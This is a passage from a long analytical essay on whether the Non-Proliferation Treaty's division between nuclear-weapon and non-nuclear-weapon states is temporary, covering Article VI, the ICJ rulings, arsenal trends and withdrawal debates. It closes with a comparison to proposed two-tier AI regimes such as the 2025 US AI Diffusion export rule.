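The five nuclear-weapon states have the most reason to like the treaty as it is. Some of their allies may feel much the same, since they have nuclear protection and most of them boycotted the ban treaty's negotiations. Iran is the clearest candidate for a state that stays because it has no tolerable alternative, and a few others may be doing the same more quietly. The 122 votes for the ban treaty suggest that most members fall between these groups. They want to keep the prohibition on new nuclear states but do not approve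 of the exemption for five. They live with it because the nuclear powers will not accept an equal treaty and having no treaty would be worse.

Members' acceptance of the NPT as better than the alternatives counts heavily against the claim that most of the world wants to be rid of it. Black South Africans never accepted apartheid in this way. But this acceptance does not show that members think the two classes are fair, just as keeping an underpaid job does not show that a worker thinks the pay is fair. Many members also accepted the inequality on a condition. In 1995 they gave up their right to a renewal date in exchange for promises about disarmament, and they have reminded the nuclear-weapon states of those promises ever since.

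## What Article VI obliges the nuclear powers to do

The promises of 1995 built on Article VI, the only article of the NPT that commits the five nuclear-weapon states to work towards giving up their weapons. Defenders who call the two classes of states temporary therefore rely on it. Lawyers and diplomats have disagreed since the 1960s about how much it requires.

### The wording

Article VI is a single sentence in which every member promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: effective steps to stop the nuclear arms race "at an early date", effective steps towards nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament, with international control. General and complete disarmament, a UN goal at the time, meant abolishing nearly all national armed forces as well as nuclear weapons.

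Mexico therefore owes this duty as much as the United States does. Shaker found that all the earlier proposals for such an article had made the nuclear-weapon states alone responsible, to balance what other states were giving up. At the first review conference, in 1975, the nuclear-weapon states argued that all members were responsible for progress. Many of the others replied that the duty fell mainly on the nuclear-weapon states. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* that states without nuclear weapons are also obliged to negotiate limits on plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The nuclear powers are unlikely to scrap their last weapons if dozens of other states could quickly build some.

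Article VI sets something like a date only for ending the arms race, not for nuclear or general disarmament. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007), Christopher Ford, then an American diplomat, argues that the five nuclear powers need not eliminate their arsenals until the rest of the world is ready to disarm as well. He cites the treaty's preamble, which describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as something done "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The international lawyer Marco Roscini finds no such order in the article (Roscini 2015, *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*), and Shaker likewise concludes that nuclear negotiations do not have to wait for a general treaty. Their reading is stronger, since the article lists nuclear disarmament separately and would hardly need to if it could come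 only as part of general disarmament.

### How the negotiators arrived at it

In 1965 India and Sweden proposed that states renounce the bomb as part of a wider agreement, which would also include a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for weapons, and a freeze on making the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union refused. They said that if the subjects were tied together, disagreements about each would spread to the talks on the others, and they might end up with no agreement on any of them.

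The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 addressed disarmament only in the preamble, as statements of intention. The next month Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's delegate, proposed an article committing the nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations in good faith "with all speed and perseverance". It listed subjects for negotiation, including a complete test ban and the liquidation of existing stockpiles. Castañeda called this an "imperfect obligation" and thought that demanding specific measures in the treaty itself amounted to opposing any treaty.

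The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, kept Mexico's phrase about good faith and dropped the list. The Soviet delegate explained that states disagreed too much about particular measures to name any. Romania wanted the nuclear-weapon states to promise to adopt specific measures, and wanted members to consider the situation if there were none after five years. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, conceded that states could hardly legally bind themselves to reach agreements, and Sweden settled for smaller changes, which the superpowers accepted. These added the words "at an early date", the word "nuclear" before "disarmament", and a paragraph on testing in the preamble.

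According to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), a study of the negotiations, Sweden also tried to make a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. The attempt failed, and dissatisfied states got regular review conferences instead. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that these conferences would let states without the bomb "hold a pistol to the heads" of those with it. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, but the treaty has no provision for that case.

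Harries also found that some of the states pressing hardest for disarmament wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the option of building them. India was already moving towards a bomb by the mid-1960s. It insisted on specific measures until the end of the negotiations and then rejected the treaty. West Germany and Japan asked for a commitment to disarmament while also seeking American nuclear protection.

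These motives are a reason to doubt some of the speeches, but they do not show that the demand was unreasonable. A government may sincerely prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still want a bomb if its rivals keep theirs. Harries thinks status also mattered. In March 1967 President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told the Soviet ambassador that it was not easy to get nations to sign up for "third-class nuclear status". The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles. Governments could defend their signature at home only by presenting the treaty as a step towards disarmament, and Article VI let them do so.

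### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that it generally does not, but could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this answer, and the court's president broke the tie. All fourteen judges also declared, though the General Assembly had not asked about this, that states must pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament. The court reasoned that Article VI obliges states "to achieve a precise result" through negotiation.

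Lawyers distinguish between obligations of conduct, which a state meets by acting in a certain way, and obligations of result, which it meets by achieving a particular outcome. In *Article VI Versus Declared Nuclear Policies* (2000), John Burroughs of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, a campaigning group, defends the court's view that Article VI contains both. He points out that the article names nuclear disarmament as the subject of the talks and that the preamble mentions eliminating the weapons. He adds that in a later case, about a dam on the Danube, the court held that good faith requires states to apply a treaty so "that its purpose can be realized".

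Ford thinks the court was wrong and should not have raised the matter. The court's advisory opinions do not bind states, and one of the judges, Stephen Schwebel, described the passage on Article VI as a dictum, a remark on a question not before the court. Schwebel still voted for the conclusion, so support for it was not limited to one faction.

Ford's arguments from the text are stronger. The drafters wrote firm prohibitions in Articles I and II. In Article VI they could have written "shall conclude", but they chose "pursue", which allows for honest failure. The negotiators also rejected repeated proposals for specific obligations. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that the article did not require any disarmament agreement, because nobody could predict what the talks would produce. Ford also argues that a duty to conclude negotiations makes no sense when applied to one state. If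 Russia refused every offer, the United States would be in breach through no fault of its own, unless it accepted whatever terms Russia demanded.

Roscini is otherwise more critical of the nuclear powers than Ford, but he agrees that the duty is to negotiate. He contrasts Article VI with Article III, which requires non-nuclear-weapon states both to negotiate and to conclude agreements with the IAEA. The comparison is hard for the court's defenders to answer. It also shows that the treaty's wording is unequal, because it makes inspections compulsory but only requires negotiations on disarmament.

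### What good faith requires

A duty to try can still be demanding. Roscini cites earlier rulings on what states must do once they have promised to negotiate. In a 1969 North Sea case, the International Court of Justice held that talks are not meaningful if a state insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". In a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux, arbitrators listed ways to break such a promise, including unjustified delay and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests. Another tribunal held that states might have to give up strongly held positions to reach a compromise.

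By these standards, a nuclear-weapon state that made no serious proposals and rejected everyone else's would violate Article VI, even though nobody could blame it for the lack of a treaty. Ford's standard is looser, since he argues that a state can comply even if no negotiations take place, if it honestly sought them. He admits that, oddly, a state could satisfy the article while racing to build more weapons, as long as it kept seeking talks, whereas one that ended an arms race without negotiating might technically fall short. He would sensibly give credit for unilateral cuts.

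Good faith is hard to prove or disprove under either standard. Roscini notes that courts presume good faith until someone shows otherwise and cannot infer bad faith from failed negotiations alone. Ford observes that no country would admit to negotiating in bad faith, so a critic must rely on circumstantial evidence.

International lawyers have no agreed definition of good faith, so Sagan looks for guidance in American contract law. An authoritative summary of that law defines good faith partly as "consistency with the justified expectations of the other party", and gives "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as an example of bad faith. This approach makes later promises relevant even if they are not legally binding. At the 2000 review conference, all the members present agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including bringing the test ban treaty into force without delay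 and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

The Bush administration then withdrew from the missile defense treaty, declined to seek ratification of the test ban, and refused to discuss the thirteen steps at the 2005 conference. Sagan accepts Ford's view that the steps were not law, but he thinks that refusing even to discuss them evaded the spirit of the bargain, whatever the individual diplomats believed they were doing.

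Ford calls it "fetishism" to judge compliance by the thirteen steps, because a state might advance disarmament in other ways. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation in 2000, objects instead in Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that delegates chose vague words on purpose. They called for "an appropriate body" to "deal with" nuclear disarmament, knowing that they disagreed about what this meant. The United States took it to mean a group with no power to negotiate. A state could hardly claim that this step justified expecting anything more. But the promise to preserve the missile defense treaty was much clearer, and Sagan's complaint is strongest there. By his standard, a government may change its policy for good reasons but should explain the change to those who relied on the promise.

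### Whether the treaty is a bargain

Sagan's approach assumes there was a bargain to evade. The law professor Daniel Joyner makes the strongest claim for one in a 2011 book, which Wulf's article reviews. Joyner argues that the treaty rests on three equal pillars: nonproliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. States without the bomb insisted on the last two, and there would have been no treaty without them, so he thinks they were given in exchange for the first. He rejects the court's view that the talks must succeed, but thinks the nuclear-weapon states have broken even the duty to negotiate. In *Decoding the NPT* (Acton, Ford and Joyner, 2011), a record of his debate with Ford, he argues that their negotiations have been about arms control rather than disarmament.

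Wulf replies that arms control that reduces the number of weapons is movement towards disarmament, and that its effects are easier to measure than a government's intentions. Roscini's middle position seems right to hold that limits and reductions count if they are first steps towards elimination, but not if governments use them to put off elimination indefinitely.

Wulf also denies that nonproliferation was a favour that the nuclear-weapon states had to return. He recalls a West African official who supported a permanent treaty because he could not know what his country's neighbours would want in twenty-five years. For such states, Wulf writes, disarmament and nuclear energy were "icing on the cake". This repeats the security defense and weakens Joyner's account of an exchange in which only one side benefited from the ban on new nuclear states. It does not cancel the promise in Article VI,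 because a state that benefits from a contract can still expect the other party to perform it.

Ford makes a more damaging reply to Joyner in a talk also called *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011). He says that American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament. He also denies that a clause must carry much legal weight just because there would have been no agreement without it. Negotiators, he says, sometimes add empty phrases to give a delegation that has lost an argument something to take home. That may well be true, but if Article VI is such a phrase, defenders can't use it to prove that the inequality will end.

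By Ford's account, Joyner suggests that the breach of Article VI allows non-nuclear-weapon states to suspend the treaty between themselves and the nuclear-weapon states. Ford takes this to mean that everyone could then build a bomb. That does not follow, because a breach by the United States would not obviously release Brazil from the promise it also made to Argentina and Mexico not to acquire nuclear weapons.

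Political scientists had argued over the same question four years earlier. In *Nuclear Enlightenment and Counter-Enlightenment* (2007), William Walker described the treaty as a great bargain in which the duty to disarm ranks equally with the duty not to acquire the bomb. Joachim Krause replied in *Enlightenment and nuclear order* (2007) that this was a myth. Hiemann (2007) summarizes the exchange in *Die nukleare Ordnung in der Krise*. Krause argued that governments had pursued differing interests and shared no vision of a nuclear order. A few non-aligned states failed to get a binding commitment to disarm, and the vague formula passed with the support of a "silent majority" that depended on the superpowers. Michael Rühle, a NATO planner, agreed with Krause and added that the treaty had served to make nuclear inequality permanent.

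In a rejoinder, *International nuclear order* (2007), Walker maintained that the treaty is a contract and rejected the claim that it is not a disarmament treaty. Krause is right that the parties had mixed motives, as Harries's evidence also shows, but most contracts are between parties with different motives. Krause's account of the vote helps the treaty's critics more than he probably intended, because if the text passed on the votes of dependent states, their agreement is weaker evidence of free consent. Rühle's addition is close to what Singh alleged when he called the treaty apartheid.

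The drafters' statements do not fit Rühle's view well. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that without some progress in disarmament the treaty "will not last". William Foster, the head of the American delegation, said that all had agreed it should be a step towards nuclear disarmament. They were trying to persuade doubtful governments to accept the treaty and may have exaggerated, but they presented it as temporary, and other governments were entitled to hold them to that.

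### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, asked the International Court of Justice to rule that all nine nuclear-armed states were failing in their duty to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to take part. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that the duty had become part of customary law, which binds all states. The court's president had suggested this in 1996. Roscini disagrees, because the practice of the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty does not support it.

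The court dismissed all three cases in October 2016 without deciding what Article VI means. The majority held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because its earlier statements had not made clear to the three governments that it was accusing them of breaking the law. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court president's casting vote decided it. American courts dismissed a separate suit against the United States. An appeals court held in 2017 that private parties and foreign governments could not enforce Article VI in American courts, and that the matter belonged to the president and Congress.

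A non-nuclear-weapon state that breaks its promises faces inspectors and possibly the UN Security Council, but nothing comparable enforces Article VI. The 1996 opinion had more effect in the General Assembly. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) credits it and Article VI with leading the Assembly to call in 2016 for the negotiations that produced the nuclear ban treaty. States without the weapons could therefore claim to be carrying out their own duty under Article VI, though no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

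### Why a weak duty is a weak defense

On Ford's reading, Article VI obliges the five nuclear-weapon states only to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. They can do this without ever disarming, so the two classes could last forever without any of the five breaking the treaty. On this reading, the division is not temporary in the sense of ending on a certain date or once some condition is met.

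The court's reading would give defenders a much better reason to call the inequality temporary, because the five would be obliged to end it. But it would also make the five much harder to defend. The court set no deadline, so critics cannot say exactly when the five fell into breach, but each decade without a result makes it harder to say that they are performing the duty. A government therefore cannot use the court's reading to justify its privileges and then fall back on the weaker one when accused of breaking its word.

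Ford avoids this dilemma because he thinks the inequality would be justified even if complete disarmament never came. Defenders whose case depends on the inequality being temporary still face it. They might adopt the middle position, in which the five must negotiate seriously and be ready to compromise. That is a substantial duty, and a state can meet it even if its rivals refuse to disarm. But it does not guarantee an end to the two classes, since honest negotiations can fail for a very long time.

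Ford's point that one state cannot conclude a treaty alone is also a better defense of each nuclear-weapon state than of the five together. The United States and Russia may each have a case for blaming the other for the lack of progress, but neither excuse helps Indonesia, which accepted a lower status than both. Ford allows that members might be collectively in violation. The five do have one collective excuse for not disarming completely, since they cannot be expected to scrap their last weapons while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea keep theirs. But that is no reason to avoid negotiating deep cuts in the American and Russian arsenals, which are far larger than all the others.

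Harries suggests a way to separate the justification from the legal duty. He argues that Article VI could not specify a route to disarmament or a timetable, but made clear that the inequality "was intended to be temporary". A defender could accept Ford's account of the law and still rely on this political understanding. But Foster and Mulley could speak only for the governments of 1968, so a defender needs evidence from the five nuclear powers' later conduct to show that they still intend the inequality to end.

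## Whether the inequality can still be called temporary

An unequal rule is temporary in a useful sense only if it has an end point, the parties are moving towards it, and they face consequences if they stop. The end point can be a date or a condition. Tannenwald writes that the time horizon for ending the NPT's inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Progress gives the waiting states a reason to expect that the others' special rights will end. Without consequences, a privileged government loses nothing by delaying.

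Like the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, began with a few members that had the weapons and many that did not. It gave the owners ten years to destroy their stocks under inspection. Russia and the United States missed that deadline and a five-year extension, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Chemical weapons were easier to give up, partly because the biggest owners also had nuclear ones, so nuclear disarmament would probably take longer.

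The principles of 1995 made eliminating nuclear weapons an explicit goal of the NPT, but neither they nor Article VI sets a deadline or names a condition that would end the two classes of states.

The treaty once came close to imposing a consequence on nuclear powers that failed to disarm. Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, cite research suggesting that the negotiators saw the right to withdraw as a way to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The renewal due in 1995 added to the pressure. South African diplomats were working on a proposal for limited renewal until two weeks before the 1995 conference, when a commission led by Al Gore and Thabo Mbeki, then the deputy leaders of the United States and South Africa, changed the South African position. Dhanapala later described the extension as indefinite but conditional, though only the extension is legally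 binding, not the promises that came with it.

Nothing has replaced that leverage. Tannenwald notes that the UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing non-proliferation but not disarmament. States without nuclear weapons regularly propose formal monitoring of disarmament, and the nuclear powers firmly reject it. Thakur, Boulden and Weiss (2008), in *Can the NPT Regime be fixed or should it be abandoned?*, call relying on the Council for enforcement deeply problematic, partly because its permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states. The drafters may have had good reasons to leave out a deadline in 1968, but it is harder to see why a government that meant to disarm would refuse monitoring, since monitors could report on cuts without setting their pace.

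### How far the arsenals have fallen

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world's nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 at the peak in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, or by 83 percent. The American reduction is slightly larger. The State Department lawyer Paul Dean put it at 85 percent in 2015, in *The Role of Negotiation in International Arms Control Law*. It is now about 88 percent, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 usable ones.

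Most of the fall in the world's nuclear warheads came in the 1990s. Over the forty years since the peak, the total fell by an average of about 1,450 a year. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that in the latest year it fell by 144, while the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, of which about 2,400 are left. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle old ones.

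The American stockpile is still shrinking, but only by roughly 15 warheads a year, from 3,822 in September 2017 to about 3,700 now. At that pace, eliminating it would take about 250 years.

These cuts were necessary for disarmament and probably made the world safer, but they did not reduce the inequality between the two classes. A state with 3,700 warheads has the same rights under the treaty as one with 31,000, and Mexico is still not allowed any warheads. Only complete disarmament would end the inequality, and the five nuclear-weapon states are now moving away from it. The table combines estimates by Kristensen and colleagues with plans described in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), published by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

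| Nuclear-weapon state | Usable warheads, early 2026 | Plans and prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Modernizing its remaining long-range forces, probably with more warheads on each missile |
| United States | 3,700 | New missiles, submarines and bombers; deployed warheads likely to increase |
| China | 620 | Fastest growth of any arsenal; may pass 1,000 by 2030 |
| France | 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
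| United Kingdom | 225 | The government raised its upper limit to 260 in 2021 |

Britain previously planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads. If China reached 1,000 warheads, it would still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the main limits in the meantime. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said the two governments were not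 talking and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes a joint statement that promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set out no steps to limit arsenals. The five nuclear-weapon states had gone further in January 2022, when they named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Some remarks were hopeful. Trump said that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, though he said deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Xi said the weapons should be destroyed over time, and did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But no negotiations had begun by early December.

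Outsiders are also finding it harder to judge progress. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and France did the same in 2026. New START's expiry ended the declarations that gave official figures on American and Russian deployments. Brazil has to account to inspectors for its nuclear material, while other governments must estimate the five arsenals partly from historical records and occasional leaks.

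Tannenwald thinks weapon numbers matter more when combined with signs that the nuclear powers do not mean to keep their weapons forever, such as ratifying the test ban, forgoing modernization and promising not to use nuclear weapons first. The five states have done worse on these measures than on numbers. The United States has never ratified the test ban, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All five are modernizing, and only China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2010 Britain and France signed a fifty-year agreement to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. A privilege that its holders expect to need until 2060 is temporary only in a very loose sense, even if a government may sensibly maintain weapons that it hopes to give up one day.

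Tannenwald concluded that the NPT, which was meant to transform the nuclear order, had become a way of preserving it. She wrote this when New START was in force and President Obama was proposing further cuts with Russia. Her conclusion is much better supported now that New START has expired and usable stockpiles are growing.

### The case for patience

Dean argued in 2015 that the United States had met its duty under Article VI "by continuously pursuing negotiations", some of which had led to major treaties. He also explained well why disarmament is slow. The central obligation in New START took about ten lines, but the treaty ran to 356 pages because each side needed detailed rules for inspecting the other's bases. His defense depended on continuous negotiations, so it is much weaker now that there are none. Defenders could use Ford's looser standard, under which a state complies if it honestly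 seeks talks, and point to Rubio's call for a wider agreement. Wanting to include China is reasonable, but China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, and keeping the old limits for a while would not have prevented talks with it.

Another defense is that disarmament has to wait for a safer world. Ford (2007), in *Achieving and Sustaining Nuclear Weapons Elimination*, listed six conditions for reaching zero and staying there:

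- less tension and more trust between states;
- confidence that every state will keep its non-proliferation promises;
- an end to illicit weapons programmes and the trade that supplies them;
- an end to other weapons of mass destruction;
- non-nuclear ways of meeting any remaining need for deterrence;
- safeguards against a state secretly rebuilding its arsenal, with a strong response if one tried.

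Ford called the list speculative and incomplete. He pointed out that the superpower arms race ended suddenly when relations between the two sides changed, which hardly anyone had predicted. The stockpile figures support him, since the largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War.

If the inequality is to end only when Ford's conditions are met, though, most states can do little but wait. Indonesia can keep every promise it has made and still see disarmament put off because North Korea broke its own. The most dangerous tensions are between the nuclear powers themselves, so they would keep their privilege because of a rivalry they are largely responsible for. The American government later based an initiative called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament on the same idea. Pretorius and Sauer report that South Africa and some scholars denounced it as an excuse for delay. Most of Ford's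 conditions also concern the last step to zero. The United States and Russia could each cut to 1,000 warheads without meeting them, and each would still have more than any other state has today.

Defenders can also argue that the duties of the two classes were never conditional on each other. Nothing in Article II makes the promise not to build a bomb depend on disarmament. Keeping the duties separate also protects neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil from each other. But if the duties are separate, the non-nuclear states must keep their promise however long the five nuclear-weapon states take to disarm. The argument protects the ban on new nuclear states by removing the consequence for delay that would make the inequality temporary.

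### Whether a broken promise releases other members

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows states to respond to a material breach of a treaty, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Pretorius and Sauer explain that NPT members would disagree about whether the nuclear powers have committed one. The five can say that they have greatly reduced their stockpiles and still seek a world without nuclear weapons. Most other members can answer that the remaining arsenals, their modernization and a new arms race violate Article VI. No international court has settled the matter.

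Even proving a breach would do little to help most members. The other parties could suspend or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, which would require the consent of American allies such as Japan. A state specially affected by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, but its promises to its neighbours would remain in place.

A member can suspend its duties towards everyone only if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, since one state's secret weapons would endanger all those that had given theirs up. The rule fits a hidden bomb programme in a non-nuclear-weapon state well but fits a failure to disarm badly, because the nuclear powers already had their weapons when the others joined, and keeping them leaves the military position much as it was. A large build-up might be different. If China's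 arsenal grew several times over, for example, Vietnam could argue that it faced a danger it had not accepted when it joined.

### Leaving the treaty in protest

A state can also leave lawfully under Article X without proving a breach. In a 2009 article that Pretorius and Sauer discuss, Thomas Doyle argued that the treaty's members share a general will to protect humanity from nuclear war. If the nuclear powers subvert the treaty and staying would make non-nuclear states complicit in defeating that purpose, he argued, those states may withdraw, which he compared to civil disobedience. His argument does not justify building a bomb, because a state that left the NPT and armed itself would defeat the purpose it claimed to defend.

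Pretorius and Sauer turn this into a political strategy. They want a large group of states to be willing to leave the NPT together. These states would all have good inspection records and no nuclear-armed ally, and would be bound by the nuclear ban treaty or a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. Such a group would be hard to portray as seeking nuclear weapons, and inspections could continue under another agreement. Pretorius and Sauer argue that by staying, these states help to legitimate arsenals they oppose, and that without the NPT the nuclear powers would look like "nuclear rogues" and might eventually join the ban treaty. Pretorius and Sauer admit that few governments currently support the idea.

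The plan is weak because of the kind of state it relies on. If the departing states were still bound by other treaties not to build a bomb, the nuclear powers would keep the restraint they value most and could largely ignore the protest. If the departing states were free to build one, the threat would be serious, but carrying it out would endanger them and their neighbours. The nuclear powers would lose some legitimacy either way. But India, Pakistan and Israel have kept their weapons for decades without the NPT's recognition, so losing that recognition probably would not make Russia or the United States disarm.

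The diplomat Sergio Duarte warns that states leaving the NPT would give up their legal claim to disarmament under Article VI. Pretorius and Sauer, who discuss his objections, reply that this loss must be weighed against the legitimacy that membership gives the existing arsenals. Duarte also fears that the treaty's collapse would spread nuclear weapons. Pretorius and Sauer expect most states to stay non-nuclear, but concede that some might not.

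How a government should weigh this depends on its estimates of the risks. Suppose a mass exit had a 20 percent chance of starting an arms race between a state and its rival. In the earlier game, an arms race would take the state from 0 to −2, so the expected loss is 0.4. If the exit also had a 2 percent chance of producing complete disarmament, disarmament would have to be worth more than 20 to the state to outweigh that loss, or ten times the damage from a local arms race. It might well be worth that much. But 2 percent may be too optimistic, and an arms race would harm a state with a dangerous neighbour long before the state saw any benefit.

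Members have milder ways to object. Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 because a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place. A walkout avoids the risks of leaving the treaty and does not weaken the protection that members give one another, as refusing stronger inspections does.

### Defending the hierarchy without a time limit

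Ford is right that the ban on new nuclear states can be worth keeping without a time limit. Senegal, for example, would gain nothing from a new nuclear state in Africa, however badly the five nuclear-weapon states had behaved. Tannenwald accepts that most states still see non-proliferation as in their national interest. She quotes an American official who said that slow disarmament would disappoint many members but not threaten the treaty's integrity, whereas an Iranian arsenal would be an "existential threat" to it.

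Security is a much weaker justification for letting the five keep their weapons forever. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, expects the end of New START and the growth of nuclear forces to damage the NPT's legitimacy and make it harder for members to solve problems together. If he is right, dropping the promise of disarmament would make the ban on new nuclear states harder to enforce.

Keeping a nuclear arsenal permanently also means accepting a continuing risk of nuclear war. If that risk were 1 percent a year, as in Garwin's example, the chance of at least one nuclear war during the 250 years implied by the present pace of American cuts would be about 92 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would still be about 22 percent. Nye may be right that abolition would be more dangerous than deterrence under present conditions, but defending a permanent hierarchy on security grounds requires believing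 that this will always be true.

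## Proposals for AI rules that divide states into two classes

In a two-tier AI regime, some states are allowed to develop the most capable AI systems, and others agree not to or are prevented from doing so. No treaty sets up such a regime, but in 2025 the United States adopted export rules that sorted nearly every country into a class. It withdrew them four months later. Researchers and company heads have since proposed other arrangements, some of which would divide states while others would apply the same rules to all of them.

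States could create two classes of states under AI rules by treaty, as they did with the NPT, and each government could then decide whether to sign. Governments can impose export controls without the agreement of the countries affected. The cost of computing can also keep most countries from building the best systems, even if no rule forbids it.

### The cost of computing

Developers train the most capable AI systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can supply. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that the American firm Nvidia has 88 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Three American companies sell well over 60 percent of cloud computing.

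An NZ Herald report contrasts a computing hub being built in Texas, at an estimated cost of US$60 billion, with one at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The Argentine hub, among the country's most advanced, occupied a converted room and used ageing chips. "We are losing," said Nicolás Wolovick, the computer scientist who ran it.

Argentina never promised to stay out of frontier AI, and nobody forbade it to compete, so it has no treaty to leave and no promise from the leading countries to invoke. But the concentration that separates those countries from the rest also makes deliberate control easier. A government with authority over a few suppliers can decide who gets AI chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could set conditions for nuclear fuel until 1977.

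### The American diffusion rule

The United States used export controls on computers in this way long before modern AI. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes India's attempt to buy an American supercomputer in the 1980s. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually allowed the sale of a mid-powered model. Two years later American officials faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

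On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. Earlier controls had required licences for chips going to a limited list of countries, including Afghanistan, Armenia and Bahrain. The new rule covered the whole world.

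The AI Diffusion rule divided countries into three groups, although the main division was between the first group and the other two. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, capped exports to about 120 countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China and Russia were already under a ban, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so the rule mattered most to the middle group.

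Each middle country's basic cap through 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI, counted as 15,824 units, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. The American company xAI had already put 100,000 in one data center in Memphis. A government could roughly double its country's cap by reaching a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

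Large cloud companies could build in middle countries by a separate route. An approved American company had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent in all the middle countries together and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. A company with a million chips could therefore place up to 70,000 in India, but it could not do the same in Brazil, Poland and Kenya as well, because the total would exceed 250,000. Most of the company's computing power would stay in the United States and allied countries, regardless of customer demand.

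Middle countries made no promise to forgo advanced AI and could use any chips they obtained to develop it, but Washington limited the number. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls this "metered access". The Commerce Department would check compliance through licences, company reports and security requirements for data centers. The rule had no end date, though an American administration could change it without asking any other government.

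The next administration did so in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement. Washington thus both imposed and lifted the caps on the countries in the middle group. The NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have more legal protection, since nobody can change their duties without an amendment, but for the same reason a change of government in one country will not free them.

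### Controls on access after the rule

The idea of keeping other countries behind outlasted the rule. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep developing secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither would "overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". The two countries would still get more computing power than most.

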